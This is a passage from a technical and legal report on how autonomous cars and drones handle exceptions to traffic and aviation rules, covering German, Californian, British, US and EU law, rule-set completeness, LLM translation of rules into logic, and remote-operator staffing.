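Section 16 of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences contains a general defence of necessity, which can justify an offence if it averts a present danger that nothing else could avert, the protected interest clearly outweighs the harmed one, and the act is an appropriate means. Fisher and colleagues' description of German law in 2020 is therefore too absolute. They say it forbids speeding even in life-threatening situations, because nobody should endanger one person to save another. A court applies the defence to the facts of a case. A programmer could not turn it into a simple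 rule such as "exceed the limit by 30 km/h if a passenger is ill", because whether speeding is justified depends on the traffic, the illness and whether an ambulance could come instead.

### Responsibility for an approved violation

If the car crosses the line with the supervisor's approval and hits a cyclist, German law makes the car's keeper liable for the injury whether or not the keeper did anything wrong, so the supervisor does not bear the whole responsibility. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, gives force majeure as the only general exception to this liability, and a fault in the vehicle's automation does not normally qualify. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without first establishing which person or component failed.

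The technical supervisor is liable under general tort law for a negligent or intentional breach of duty. The law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but it does not presume this of the supervisor. The cyclist would therefore have to prove the breach, for instance by showing that the supervisor approved the manoeuvre although a lorry hid the oncoming lane from the camera. The manufacturer may also be liable if the vehicle was defective.

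Records help to separate these possibilities. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must store data including the number and times of releases, commands sent to the vehicle, its position and speed, and its software version. The events that require storage include interventions by the supervisor. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can obtain these data, together with the supervisor's name and qualifications, when it needs them to monitor safe operation. An injured person can ask the keeper for data needed to pursue a claim.

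*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by the German industry association Bitkom, proposes letting a company serve as technical supervisor, with clearly assigned roles for its staff. This would suit large fleets, in which a vehicle's request may go to whichever employee is free. The change would not affect the keeper's liability to the cyclist, but it could make it harder to establish who judged a particular manoeuvre, unless the company also had to record the employee's name.

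Germany so far offers little evidence of how well these arrangements work at scale. The parliamentary research service reported in May 2026 that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached the market in significant numbers. European type approval for Level 4 vehicles was still limited to small series of at most 1,500 vehicles a year.

### California: orders to a whole fleet

California's rules instead address driverless cars that get in the way of police officers and firefighters. The legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote regulations to implement it. Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, lists 1 July 2026 as the start date for the emergency-response provisions.

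An emergency official can now send a manufacturer an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. The deadline applies to the instruction, so a car in heavy traffic may take longer to leave. If vehicles violate the geofence, the DMV can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit.

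The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records commenters' objection that the department's draft went beyond the statute. The department revised the definition of an avoidance area so that the manufacturer must direct its fleet to stay away for the period the official first gives, or longer if the official extends it.

These orders affect how an operator writes a rule like R4. The vehicle needs a current list of restricted zones rather than a fixed map, because a new zone may appear during a trip and last longer than first announced. The rule must cover a car already inside a zone as well as one approaching it. The operator also cannot add a step in which an employee decides whether to obey the closure. If a passenger's destination lies inside the zone, the car has to stop outside it.

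Officials can also speak to a person. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* reports that each car needs a two-way link for this, connecting responders to a human operator who can direct the vehicle remotely.

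That human may be a remote assistant or a remote driver. The DMV adopted SAE International's definitions of both roles in its final regulations. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it cannot determine how to continue, but the vehicle still does the driving. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance. A consultation requirement such as "ask which detour to take" calls for a remote assistant. If an operator's rules hand over the steering, the operator needs a remote driver and must meet the requirements for that role.

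When an autonomous vehicle commits an ordinary traffic violation, police can give its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", because there may be no driver to ticket. The manufacturer must then report the alleged violation to the DMV. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* notes that driverless cars had previously broken traffic rules without the consequences a human driver would face.

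The notice may matter mainly as a record. In the ABC7 News report *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, although keeping score might still motivate it. He thinks the follow-up matters more. A single notice for crossing a solid line may have little effect, but twenty for the same manoeuvre would give the DMV a reason to examine the rule or software behind it.

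The notice procedure deals with a violation after it happens, whereas German law requires a judgement beforehand, while the car is waiting. An operator running the same software in both places could not simply use one rule for blocked lanes, because the German car has to stop and make a proposal before it crosses the line.

### Britain and the United Nations: approving the design

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the main judgement even earlier, when the vehicle is approved. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act defines "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A vehicle can therefore be approved even if it might sometimes break a traffic rule, but the Act gives no one on duty a general power to authorise a breach.

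The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for deciding what is acceptable. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety in Great Britain. They can guide the approval of a design, but they do not specify whether a car should cross a particular solid line. The developer still has to turn them into driving behaviour and show the regulator that the result is safe enough.

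Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. On journeys without a responsible person in the vehicle, a licensed operator also has duties. The person in charge of an authorised car is immune from many driving offences while the car drives itself. If the car breaks traffic law, the regulator can fine the authorised entity or require it to make changes. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, an operator cannot yet rely on the full authorisation scheme in December 2026.

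The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems also concerns approval. WP.29, the UN forum that prepares vehicle regulations, planned to vote on it in June 2026. Under the 1958 agreement that governs these regulations, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so a regulation adopted in June could not take effect before the very end of the year. The draft would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor its performance in service. Approval would not replace a country's traffic law or permit an operator to break it.

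### The pilot's power in an emergency

US aviation law gives a pilot much more freedom. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires. Section 107.21 lets the remote pilot of a small drone deviate from the rules in Part 107 under the same conditions.

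Suppose a drone's motor begins to fail and the only clear ground is inside airspace that Part 107 closes to it. The remote pilot may decide to land there without anyone's prior approval, but must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report afterwards if it asks for one. The pilot could not use the emergency to continue filming on the way down, because the deviation from the rules must go no further than necessary.

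Section 107.21 also applies only to an emergency in flight, and a hospital's need for blood does not appear to be one. R5 may identify a delivery as important, but that does not suspend the aviation rules. The section allows the pilot to depart only from the rules in Part 107, so the pilot may still have broken some other law.

The greatest limitation of section 107.21 for norm-based autonomy is that it gives its emergency power to a person. A remote pilot who has lost the link cannot see the clear ground or order the drone to land on it. If the drone lands there under a rule written weeks earlier, the pilot made no decision during the emergency. The operator may later argue that the planned response was reasonable, but section 107.21 does not describe a standing permission for software.

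Part 107 also lets an operator apply to the FAA in advance for a waiver of certain rules, including the requirement to keep the drone in sight. The operator must describe the whole proposed operation and explain why it would be safe. A waiver gives the operator definite conditions to put into the rule set, but getting one takes far longer than an emergency decision, and it covers only the operation the FAA approved.

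In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight without individual waivers. It would move much of the responsibility from individual pilots to the organisation operating the drones. An operations supervisor would oversee the whole operation, and flight coordinators would monitor flights and intervene when necessary. The drones would largely fly themselves, and staff would give them a limited set of commands instead of controlling them by hand.

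Under this arrangement, an emergency exception might let a flight coordinator order an early landing but not choose an unusual path down. The operator would have to prepare most emergency responses in advance and provide commands for the rest. However, the proposal does not authorise any flights, and the final rule may differ. Until a final Part 108 takes effect, an operator needs a waiver or another existing approval, and should not build a rule set around the proposed roles.

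### European drone zones

In the European Union, Article 15 of Implementing Regulation 2019/947 lets each member state define geographical zones for drones, for reasons of safety, security, privacy or the environment. A state can close a zone completely, set conditions for flying there, require operators to get authorisation before the flight, or admit only drones with certain features. States must publish the zones in a common digital format that software can load.

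"Restricted zone" in R4 could therefore refer to several rules. One zone may be closed to all drones, while another is open to drones that transmit their identity. An operator who treats both as closed keeps the rule set simple but gives up some lawful routes. An operator who wants to use the second zone needs a rule that checks the drone's equipment as well as the map.

The operator normally has to meet the member state's conditions before the drone enters a published zone. For the lower-risk flights in the regulation's "open" category, a separate rule keeps drones away from places where an emergency response is under way, unless the responsible emergency services give permission. A medical drone heading for an accident would therefore need their permission even if no published zone covered the site.

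The regulation that sets up the EU's aviation safety system also allows national authorities to grant exemptions in urgent, unforeseeable circumstances or for urgent operational needs, if safety and other conditions are met. An operator cannot assume that an authority will grant one during a flight.

### Judgement on the spot and exceptions in writing

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct from indirect control. Under direct control, a person can intervene in the system's actions. Indirect control depends on how far people can trust the system to perform, based on its design and testing. Section 107.21 relies on direct control, and the British approval scheme mainly on indirect control. Germany combines the two by requiring the vehicle to have a tested procedure for stopping and proposing a manoeuvre, and a person to then judge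 the case.

| Law | Who may allow an exception | When | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, sections 1d to 1l | The technical supervisor, for a manoeuvre that does not endanger road safety | During the trip, usually after the vehicle has stopped | The keeper, regardless of fault; the supervisor, if at fault; possibly the manufacturer |
| California, emergency geofencing | The emergency official controls the zone and its duration | The manufacturer must direct its fleet within two minutes | The manufacturer, whose permit is at risk |
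| United Kingdom, 2024 Act | No general power to approve single violations; the regulator approves the vehicle | Before use, once the scheme is in operation | The authorised self-driving entity and, on some journeys, a licensed operator |
| UN regulation on automated driving | None over national traffic law | Approval comes before use | Depends on national law |
| United States, section 107.21 | The remote pilot in command | Immediately, in an in-flight emergency | The remote pilot, who must report if asked |
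| United States, Part 107 waiver | The FAA | Before the flight | The waiver holder and the remote pilot |
| European drone zones | The member state's authority, or a body it designates | Normally before the flight | The drone operator and the remote pilot |

An open exception can cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, but it depends on somebody who understands the situation and has time to act. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's warning, made at talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgement. A technical supervisor who releases dozens of cars a day could also start approving by reflex.

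A vehicle can use a written exception even when the link is down, and engineers can test the exception before the vehicle moves. But whoever writes it has to foresee the emergency and describe it in terms that the vehicle can detect. A broad exception, such as "enter a restricted zone if safety requires it", moves the difficult judgement into the software. A narrow one, such as "enter the northern strip of this zone if the battery cannot reach any other landing place", is easier to check and an authority is more likely to approve it, but it applies only to that strip.

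A US operator of the example drone could give R4 two exceptions. The first would apply when the responsible authority has authorised the flight to enter the zone, which the software can check against a stored authorisation. The second would apply when the remote pilot orders the drone to enter during an in-flight emergency. In that case, the software can check only that the order came from the pilot.

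Neither exception is certain to help if the link fails and every way out crosses a restricted zone. R3 then requires the drone to return to base, R4 forbids the only routes, and the pilot can no longer give the order. Unless the operator obtained authorisation for one of those routes before take-off, the drone needs a rule that keeps it out of restricted zones and specifies where it must land.

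## Covering emergencies: how many rules are enough

R1 to R5 do not cover a drone that loses its link when every way out crosses a restricted zone. An operator can add a rule for this case, but will then think of others, such as a low battery over a lake or a lost link on a medical flight. Mercier and colleagues expected a complete set to need a great many rules. The number of rules needed depends on how many distinctions they have to make, and it is usually far smaller than the number of things that can happen.

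### Situations and rules

Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations, so n conditions give 2ⁿ situations. The example's five conditions give 32, ten would give 1,024, and 20 would give 1,048,576. At one minute each, an operator could review 32 situations in about half an hour, but reviewing 1,048,576 would take about two years without a break.

A rule applies regardless of the conditions it leaves out, so each situation doesn't need its own rule. R1 includes only the battery condition, so it applies in 16 of the 32 situations. In general, a rule that includes k of the n conditions covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ situations. With 20 conditions, R1 would still be one line long but would cover 524,288 situations.

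The number of situations is therefore the maximum number of rules needed. A rule set would approach that maximum only if changing almost any condition nearly always changed the right response. In the most extreme case, changing any one condition would always reverse the answer, so every rule would have to specify every condition. Twenty conditions would then need 524,288 rules, even with a default response covering the other half of the situations. Real rules can leave out many conditions. For example, a rule to stop at a red light doesn't need to mention the weather or the time of day.

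Recorded traffic also contains far fewer combinations than the possible maximum. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe traffic scenes with 227 tags for such things as road type, markings and weather. If the tags were independent, they would allow 2²²⁷ combinations, a 69-digit number, although some tags exclude each other. The researchers divided 5,897 recorded Chinese scenarios into 104,608 segments and found only 896 different combinations. This is encouraging for routine driving but weaker evidence about emergencies, because the rarest combinations may never have been recorded, even though the recordings include high-risk scenes.

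### Why rules multiply

A simple prohibition can grow into many rules. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) collected 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line on roads.

A driver must not cross the line or drive on it, even to turn left. As an exception, a driver may cross a line that marks the edge of the carriageway, but must not cross an edge line on the left to park on the verge behind it. Cargo must not stick out over the centre line unless it is properly stowed, keeping it on the near side would endanger traffic to the right, and letting it stick out would not endanger oncoming traffic.

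Some conditions matter only in combination. A driver may overtake beside a solid line if the car stays clear of the line and keeps enough distance from others. A narrow lane does not by itself rule out overtaking. But if the lane is so narrow that the car could pass only by crossing the line, the driver must not begin to overtake. Under a further rule, a driver who began overtaking before the line started must break off if the car can continue only in the other lane.

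R1 can grow in the same way. Landing on the spot is a poor response over a lake, so the operator adds an exception that sends the drone to the nearest shore. The shore may be out of range, so a second exception makes the drone land on the water and switch on a locator beacon. These exceptions add two conditions, which raises the number of situations from 32 to 128, but the number of rules rises only from five to seven.

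Exceptions like these are fairly easy to think of, because an operator only has to imagine applying R1 over water to see what is wrong with it. Combinations of conditions are harder to anticipate. R3 deals with a lost link, and a ring of restricted zones is manageable while the pilot can still give orders, so an operator who considers each condition separately will find nothing to fix.

### The situations left to the default

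A decision table helps an operator find missing rules. It lists combinations of conditions with the required response to each, and merges combinations that have the same response. For the example rule set, two conditions determine which obligation applies:

| Battery low | Link lost | Number of situations | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 8 | Land on the spot (R1) |
| No | Yes | 8 | Return to base (R3) |
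| Yes | Yes | 8 | Both R1 and R3 apply |
| No | No | 8 | None, so the default decides |

The rows add up to 32 situations and do not overlap, so the table leaves none out. R2, R4 and R5 restrict how the drone may act in each row, but none of them requires it to land or to fly anywhere.

Under a permissive default, the drone may do anything that R2, R4 and R5 do not restrict, so the rule set is formally complete. An empty rule set would be complete in the same sense, so the important test is whether the operator would accept the result in each of the eight situations in the last row.

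In four of the eight cases, the drone has a route out that avoids restricted zones, and the default works well. The drone continues its flight, does not land on anyone and, on an emergency medical flight, asks before choosing a landing place.

In the other four situations, every way out crosses a restricted zone, which could happen if an authority closed the surrounding airspace during the flight. If the ground below is clear, the drone may land there, but no rule requires it to. If there are people below, it may hover above them, and no rule requires it to look for clear ground inside the enclosed area while it still has power. When the battery runs low, R1 and R2 will conflict. The operator could prevent this by adding one rule for all four situations that requires the drone to ask where to land while the link and battery are still good.

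An operator can apply the same method to a larger rule set by leaving the default out of the check, listing the situations that no rule settles, and deciding whether the default is acceptable for each group of situations. Including the default in the check would hide the unsettled situations.

### Evidence from traffic and aviation rules

Researchers have tried to turn existing rules for human drivers and pilots into logic that software can check. The Rules of the Air, for piloted aircraft, run to about 15,000 words. In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues judged that formalising all of them would not be practically feasible, because people can interpret some passages in several ways. They reached this judgement without attempting the task, and before most of the work on automatic translation of rules into logic.

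Sogokon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Webster and colleagues formalised three passages:

- Two aircraft approaching head-on, with a danger of collision, must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi on certain parts of an aerodrome without permission.

Even this small selection contains an exception and a permission requirement. The researchers then used a model checker, a program that explores the possible behaviour of a mathematical model, to test whether a model of an unmanned aircraft obeyed the three rules. The result applies to the real aircraft only if the formulas capture the rules' meaning and the model matches the aircraft. Some requirements also refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and Sogokon and colleagues see no way to formalise those at present.

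Road rules have similar problems. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) finds that the UK Highway Code contains many exceptions, rules that conflict in some contexts, and guidance that is open to interpretation. Rule 163 tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in", without defining either limit. Driving instructors spend much of their time on such special cases, and a large part of the driving test checks whether learners interpret the rules in the same way. Another rule says not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, which software can apply only by making assumptions about what that driver will do.

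Formalising an open term means choosing numbers. German law requires a driver to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) includes this rule in a system that checks a car's planned actions, using the speed of the vehicle ahead and the hardest braking of each vehicle. A simple version of the calculation is:

```
safe distance = v × t  +  v² / (2 × b)  −  u² / (2 × c)

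v, u   speed of the car and of the vehicle ahead
t      the car's reaction time
b, c   hardest braking of the car and of the vehicle ahead
```

If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car reacts in half a second, and it can brake at 6 metres per second squared while the vehicle ahead can brake at 8, the safe distance is 15 + 75 − 56 = 34 metres. If a wet road halves both braking figures, the distance rises to about 53 metres. The law does not specify the braking figures or the reaction time, so somebody has to choose them. Under the law, drivers must "generally" keep this distance, and the formula leaves out any exceptions this allows.

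More recent projects cover more rules, but still only part of the law. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) began with Highway Code Rules 170 to 183, on junctions, and wrote them in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can convert into the logic programming language Prolog. Rules containing "MUST" or "MUST NOT" come directly from legislation, while most of the others describe how a good driver behaves, such as waiting for a "safe gap" (Rule 171). The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes other projects on selected topics such as safe distance and overtaking. Jian and colleagues labelled 310 provisions from four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard with the conditions in which each applies, but did not translate them into logic.

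An operator's task is easier than this in one respect, because operators can write rules for the machine from the start and use only conditions that it can detect. Legislators write for people who can fill in what the text leaves out, so an operator who copies a legal rule also copies its open terms.

### Automatic checks for completeness

A person can fill in a decision table for five conditions, but larger sets need software. Heimdahl and Leveson (1996) developed automatic checks in *Completeness and consistency in hierarchical state-based requirements* and tried them on the requirements for TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend.

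Their method treats the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A drone's states might be cruising, returning and landing. For each state, the completeness check has three steps:

1. Collect the conditions of every rule that applies in that state.
2. Join them with "or".
3. Test whether the combined statement is true in every case. If it isn't, the cases that make it false are gaps.

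For R1 and R3, the combined statement is "the battery is low or the link is lost". It is false in the eight situations in the last row of the table, where the battery is not low and the link is not lost. Adding a rule for these situations makes the statement true in every case. A related test finds contradictory rules.

Large systems can pass through too many sequences of states for software to list. Heimdahl and Leveson avoid listing them by analysing the written requirements directly, dividing them into smaller parts, and combining the results. Their work shows that software can check the requirements of a real aircraft system for completeness, as well as those of a small example.

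A later report on the same kind of analysis, *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, defines completeness as having a response to every possible input and every sequence of inputs. Sequences matter because each of the 32 situations describes a single moment. If a link fails, recovers and fails again, the table covers every situation along the way, but it does not show that R3 lacks an end condition.

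These checks can also report false gaps. Suppose one rule applies when the battery is below 50% and another when it is above 20%. Together they cover every level of charge, but a program that treats them as unrelated yes-or-no conditions will still report a gap where neither holds, which is impossible. If most of the reported gaps are impossible, the operator may overlook the real ones. To avoid reporting false gaps like this one, a checker needs to account for the numerical ranges in the conditions.

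No completeness check can find a condition that nobody named. R1 to R5 do not mention water, so each of the 32 situations includes flights over land and flights over a lake. If the battery runs low over the lake, R1 applies and the drone lands in the water. The checker finds no gap because R1 covers the situation. An unnamed condition therefore tends to make an existing rule give the wrong response, and the operator has to find such conditions in other ways, such as running test flights, reading accident reports or asking people who know the area.

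### Missions as flow diagrams

*Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints* (2017), by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a mission as a flow diagram of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or "constraint", which can mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot tell whether it has succeeded. The diagram specifies what the vehicle does next after each result, so the rules don't have to list everything that might cause a goal to fail. The operator can also attach limits to the mission, such as no-fly zones and actions that need permission.

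A small delivery mission for a drone might look like this:

| Goal | After success | After failure or constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fly to the clinic | Goal 2 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Land at the clinic | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 3. Unload | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Return to base and land | End | Goal 5 |
| 5. Land at the nearest clear place | End | Abort |

With three possible results for each goal, this mission can unfold in 49 ways. A tester could try them all in an afternoon by playing the part of the drone and reporting a result for each goal. Brutzman and colleagues regard checking every sequence of goals as essential to accountability, because an operator who has understood them all can take responsibility for authorising the mission.

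The diagram can deal with some causes of failure that nobody listed. If ice forms on the propellers and the drone cannot reach the clinic, goal 1 fails or runs out of time, and the drone tries to return to base, even if the operator never thought of ice. But the drone has to recognise the failure. If it mistakes a school playground for the clinic, lands there and reports success, it will go on to unload. Returning to base may also be the wrong response to ice, because ice would affect the flight home too.

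The number of sequences also grows quickly with the number of goals. Five goals with three results each allow at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences, but 20 goals could allow about 3.5 billion. The Naval Postgraduate School's design therefore excludes loops and keeps the top-level diagram small. The complicated work happens inside the goals. "Land at the clinic" involves finding the pad, judging the wind and watching for people, and a tester cannot try every version of that. A time limit ensures that each goal ends, but the drone could still behave badly before then.

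### Narrowing the operating conditions

An operator can also reduce the number of situations by restricting where and when the vehicle works. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that most automated driving systems being considered for deployment rely on a carefully limited operational design domain to keep specifying their behaviour manageable. Each condition the operator excludes halves the number of situations. Without medical flights, the example has 16 situations instead of 32, and R5 becomes unnecessary.

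This works well for conditions the operator controls, such as the purpose of a flight, but less well for conditions that can change after take-off. An operator can refuse to fly over a football match but cannot stop a crowd from gathering in a park along the route. The drone still has to detect the crowd and respond, although the response can be simpler, such as leaving the way it came. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that drones in cities face uncertain winds and constantly changing airspace, so their operators can rule out fewer conditions in advance.

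Restrictions also make the vehicle less useful, and emergencies are often the first thing that a cautious operator excludes. If a drone's rules are complete only because it never carries urgent blood, a hospital gains little from it. The operator can also exclude only the conditions it names. A ban on flying in fog won't keep the drone out of smoke unless its fog detector happens to respond to smoke too.

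### General fallback rules

One broad rule can cover every remaining gap. A drone operator might add "if no other rule settles what to do, land at the nearest clear place". The equivalent for a car is to seek a minimal risk condition. Another possible fallback is to ask the operator, but this works only if someone answers.

A fallback has to be acceptable in every situation it covers, including those that nobody examined. Stopping is often acceptable, but Jian and colleagues cite reports of a Waymo taxi that stopped illegally and held up emergency crews, and of a Baidu taxi that stopped in an intersection and caused long queues. An operator could therefore write several fallbacks, such as separate ones for ordinary roads, junctions and tunnels, and an approaching ambulance, but each brings back conditions that the general rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

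A fallback also applies only when no other rule does. The drone over the lake would never use it, because R1 already requires it to land on the spot. The operator can fix this by making R1 more general, so that a drone with a low battery must land at the nearest place that is safe for people and the drone. The rule then covers water, railways and hazards that nobody listed, but the drone's software has to determine which places are safe.

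The car-technology company Mobileye took this approach with responsibility-sensitive safety, which Sogokon and colleagues summarise in five short rules. They include not hitting anyone from behind, being careful where visibility is limited, and avoiding an accident whenever the car can do so without causing another. Mobileye then defined terms such as minimum safe distance mathematically. Five rules can apply to very many situations because most of the detail is in these definitions. Critics object that the rules aim to keep the car from being at fault in an accident, when they should aim to avoid accidents altogether.

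### Language models that draft and retrieve rules

If a complete set needs hundreds of rules, a language model might write them faster than a person. Zin and colleagues measured how accurately OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated their 20 German rules into Prolog. They gave it a list of 60 standard terms to reuse and tried three methods. Human assessors counted a translation as correct if it ran and was faithful to the original rule.

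| Method | Correct translations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Instructions to reason in four stages, with no examples | 15 |
| Ordinary wording, with 19 worked examples | 12 |
| Wording close to Logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 |

In the four-stage method, the model first identifies who is acting, what they must or may do, and any conditions, exceptions and assumed facts. It then describes the traffic scene in words, converts the description into logic, and presents the code with an explanation. The best two methods differed by three correct translations on only 20 rules, which is weak evidence that one is better.

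All three methods failed on the rule about overtaking in a narrow lane, where two conditions matter only together. The four-stage method also failed on the rule about the left-hand edge line, an exception to an exception that the other two methods translated correctly. The model left vague terms undefined, as in a condition it called "safe distance". It tended to turn instructions that depend on time, such as stopping until the light changes, into fixed prohibitions. It captured many exceptions but did not consistently establish which rule takes precedence. Operators would most want help with these features because they make rule sets grow, but the model handled them least reliably.

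*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports a similar result for TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into a logic that can express time limits. About 73% of the translations were correct. The two results involve different test rules and target languages, so comparing them doesn't show whether models improved. Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 may well make fewer mistakes. But at an error rate of 25%, a set of 310 rules would contain about 78 wrong ones, and the operator would have to check all 310 to find them.

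A fixed vocabulary may limit what a model can draft. *SafeAuto* has its model choose actions from a list that includes stopping, merging, turning and yielding, which makes the output easier for a car to use. But a rule about cargo that sticks out over a line has no obvious place in such a list, so the model would have to omit the rule or distort it.

In retrieval, the rules already exist and the software has to find those that apply to the current scene. Jian and colleagues' system tags each legal provision with the conditions it requires and retrieves the provision when all its tags are present in the scene. A provision tagged "urban road" and "work zone" would apply only where the car detects both.

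The researchers tested how well Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, could assign these tags. Recall is the share of the correct tags that the model found, and precision is the share of the tags it assigned that were correct.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a plain question | 96% | 19% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 39% | 87% |
| Model with a short trained prompt for each tag | 95% | 76% |

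With a plain question, the model found nearly all the right tags but added many wrong ones. For instance, it often added "intersection" to laws that mentioned traffic lights but not intersections. The method with a trained prompt for each tag did much better, but about a quarter of its tags were still wrong. An extra tag can do harm by narrowing where a rule applies. If the model wrongly adds "intersection" to a rule about traffic lights, the system will not retrieve that rule at a pedestrian crossing between junctions. A missing tag makes a rule apply too widely.

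Jian and colleagues also had the model turn the retrieved provisions into lists of what a car must and must not do. They scored the lists from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with lists written by people. Their system scored 0.73 for required actions and 0.77 for prohibited ones, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 for the model when given a plain question. This is a large improvement, but word overlap is a poor test of safety because a requirement that wrongly omits the word "not" could still score well.

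Neither experiment tested whether a model can name conditions that are missing from the text it receives. That ability may be more useful to an operator who has already written a small set of rules. Given R1, a language model could list places where landing on the spot would be dangerous, probably including a lake or a railway. The operator could easily reject bad suggestions, since none would become a rule without approval. For each accepted suggestion, the drone would still need a sensor or a map to detect the condition in flight.

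## Asking the operator, and what happens when no answer comes

A single rule to ask the operator can replace many detailed rules. Because R5 leaves the choice of landing place to a person, the operator does not need separate rules about lakes, railways and school playgrounds for emergency medical flights. But the operator needs someone on duty for every such flight, and the answer has to reach the drone in time to be used.

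### How a request can fail

A vehicle may be unable to send its question because the link to the operator is down, as when a drone is behind a hill or a car is in a tunnel. The event that makes the vehicle need help can also break the link. A power cut, for example, can disable both the traffic signals and the local phone masts.

The answer may also come too late. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that messages between Waymo's driverless taxis and its remote assistants take about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the link adds little delay. But if the assistant needs ten seconds to look at the scene and decide, the car travels 139 metres. Consultation therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as which detour to take, while the car has to brake for a child in the road without asking.

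Asking earlier gives the operator more time to answer. A drone ten minutes from a clinic could ask about its landing site immediately, but a crowd might gather there before it arrives.

Even when the link works and the operator answers quickly, too many vehicles may send requests at once, and the requests then wait in a queue.

A quick answer can also be wrong. According to Blasting News, US accident investigators found that a remote assistant had told a Waymo car to pass a school bus whose warning lights were flashing. German law requires vehicles to check the manoeuvres a supervisor specifies, and such checks might catch some of these mistakes.

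### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles, each of which asks for help once every five hours, and each answer takes one minute. If a city-wide fault makes every vehicle ask four times an hour, the workload grows twentyfold:

```
operators busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per answer / 60

ordinary day       1,000 × 0.2 × 1 / 60  =   3.3
city-wide fault    1,000 × 4   × 1 / 60  =  66.7
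```

The company needs more than four operators even on an ordinary day, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and the answers average about one minute but vary in length, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) predicts that with four operators about two-thirds of the vehicles will wait, and the average wait over all requests will be about a minute. With six operators, only about 15% will wait, and the average will fall to about three seconds.

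Two spare operators are normally enough because vehicles need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen tree or a door that won't close, and hundreds are unlikely to need it in the same minute. A power cut gives every vehicle the same problem at once, so two operators are no longer enough.

The six operators can answer 360 requests an hour, but the fault would produce up to 4,000. After 15 minutes, about 575 vehicles would be waiting. The queue would level off at about 910 only because waiting vehicles do not send another request. Each vehicle would then wait about two and a half hours.

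Keeping 67 operators on duty would be expensive, since nearly all of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. They would also have almost no spare capacity during the fault. If all 1,000 vehicles sent requests in the same minute, 67 operators would need 15 minutes to answer them.

When hundreds of cars ask whether they may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, one employee can decide for the whole area and send the decision to every car, which takes less work than answering each car separately. This works only for questions with the same answer everywhere, so it would not help a car whose way is blocked by a fire engine.

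### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. This was a permission requirement, since the car had already chosen what to do.

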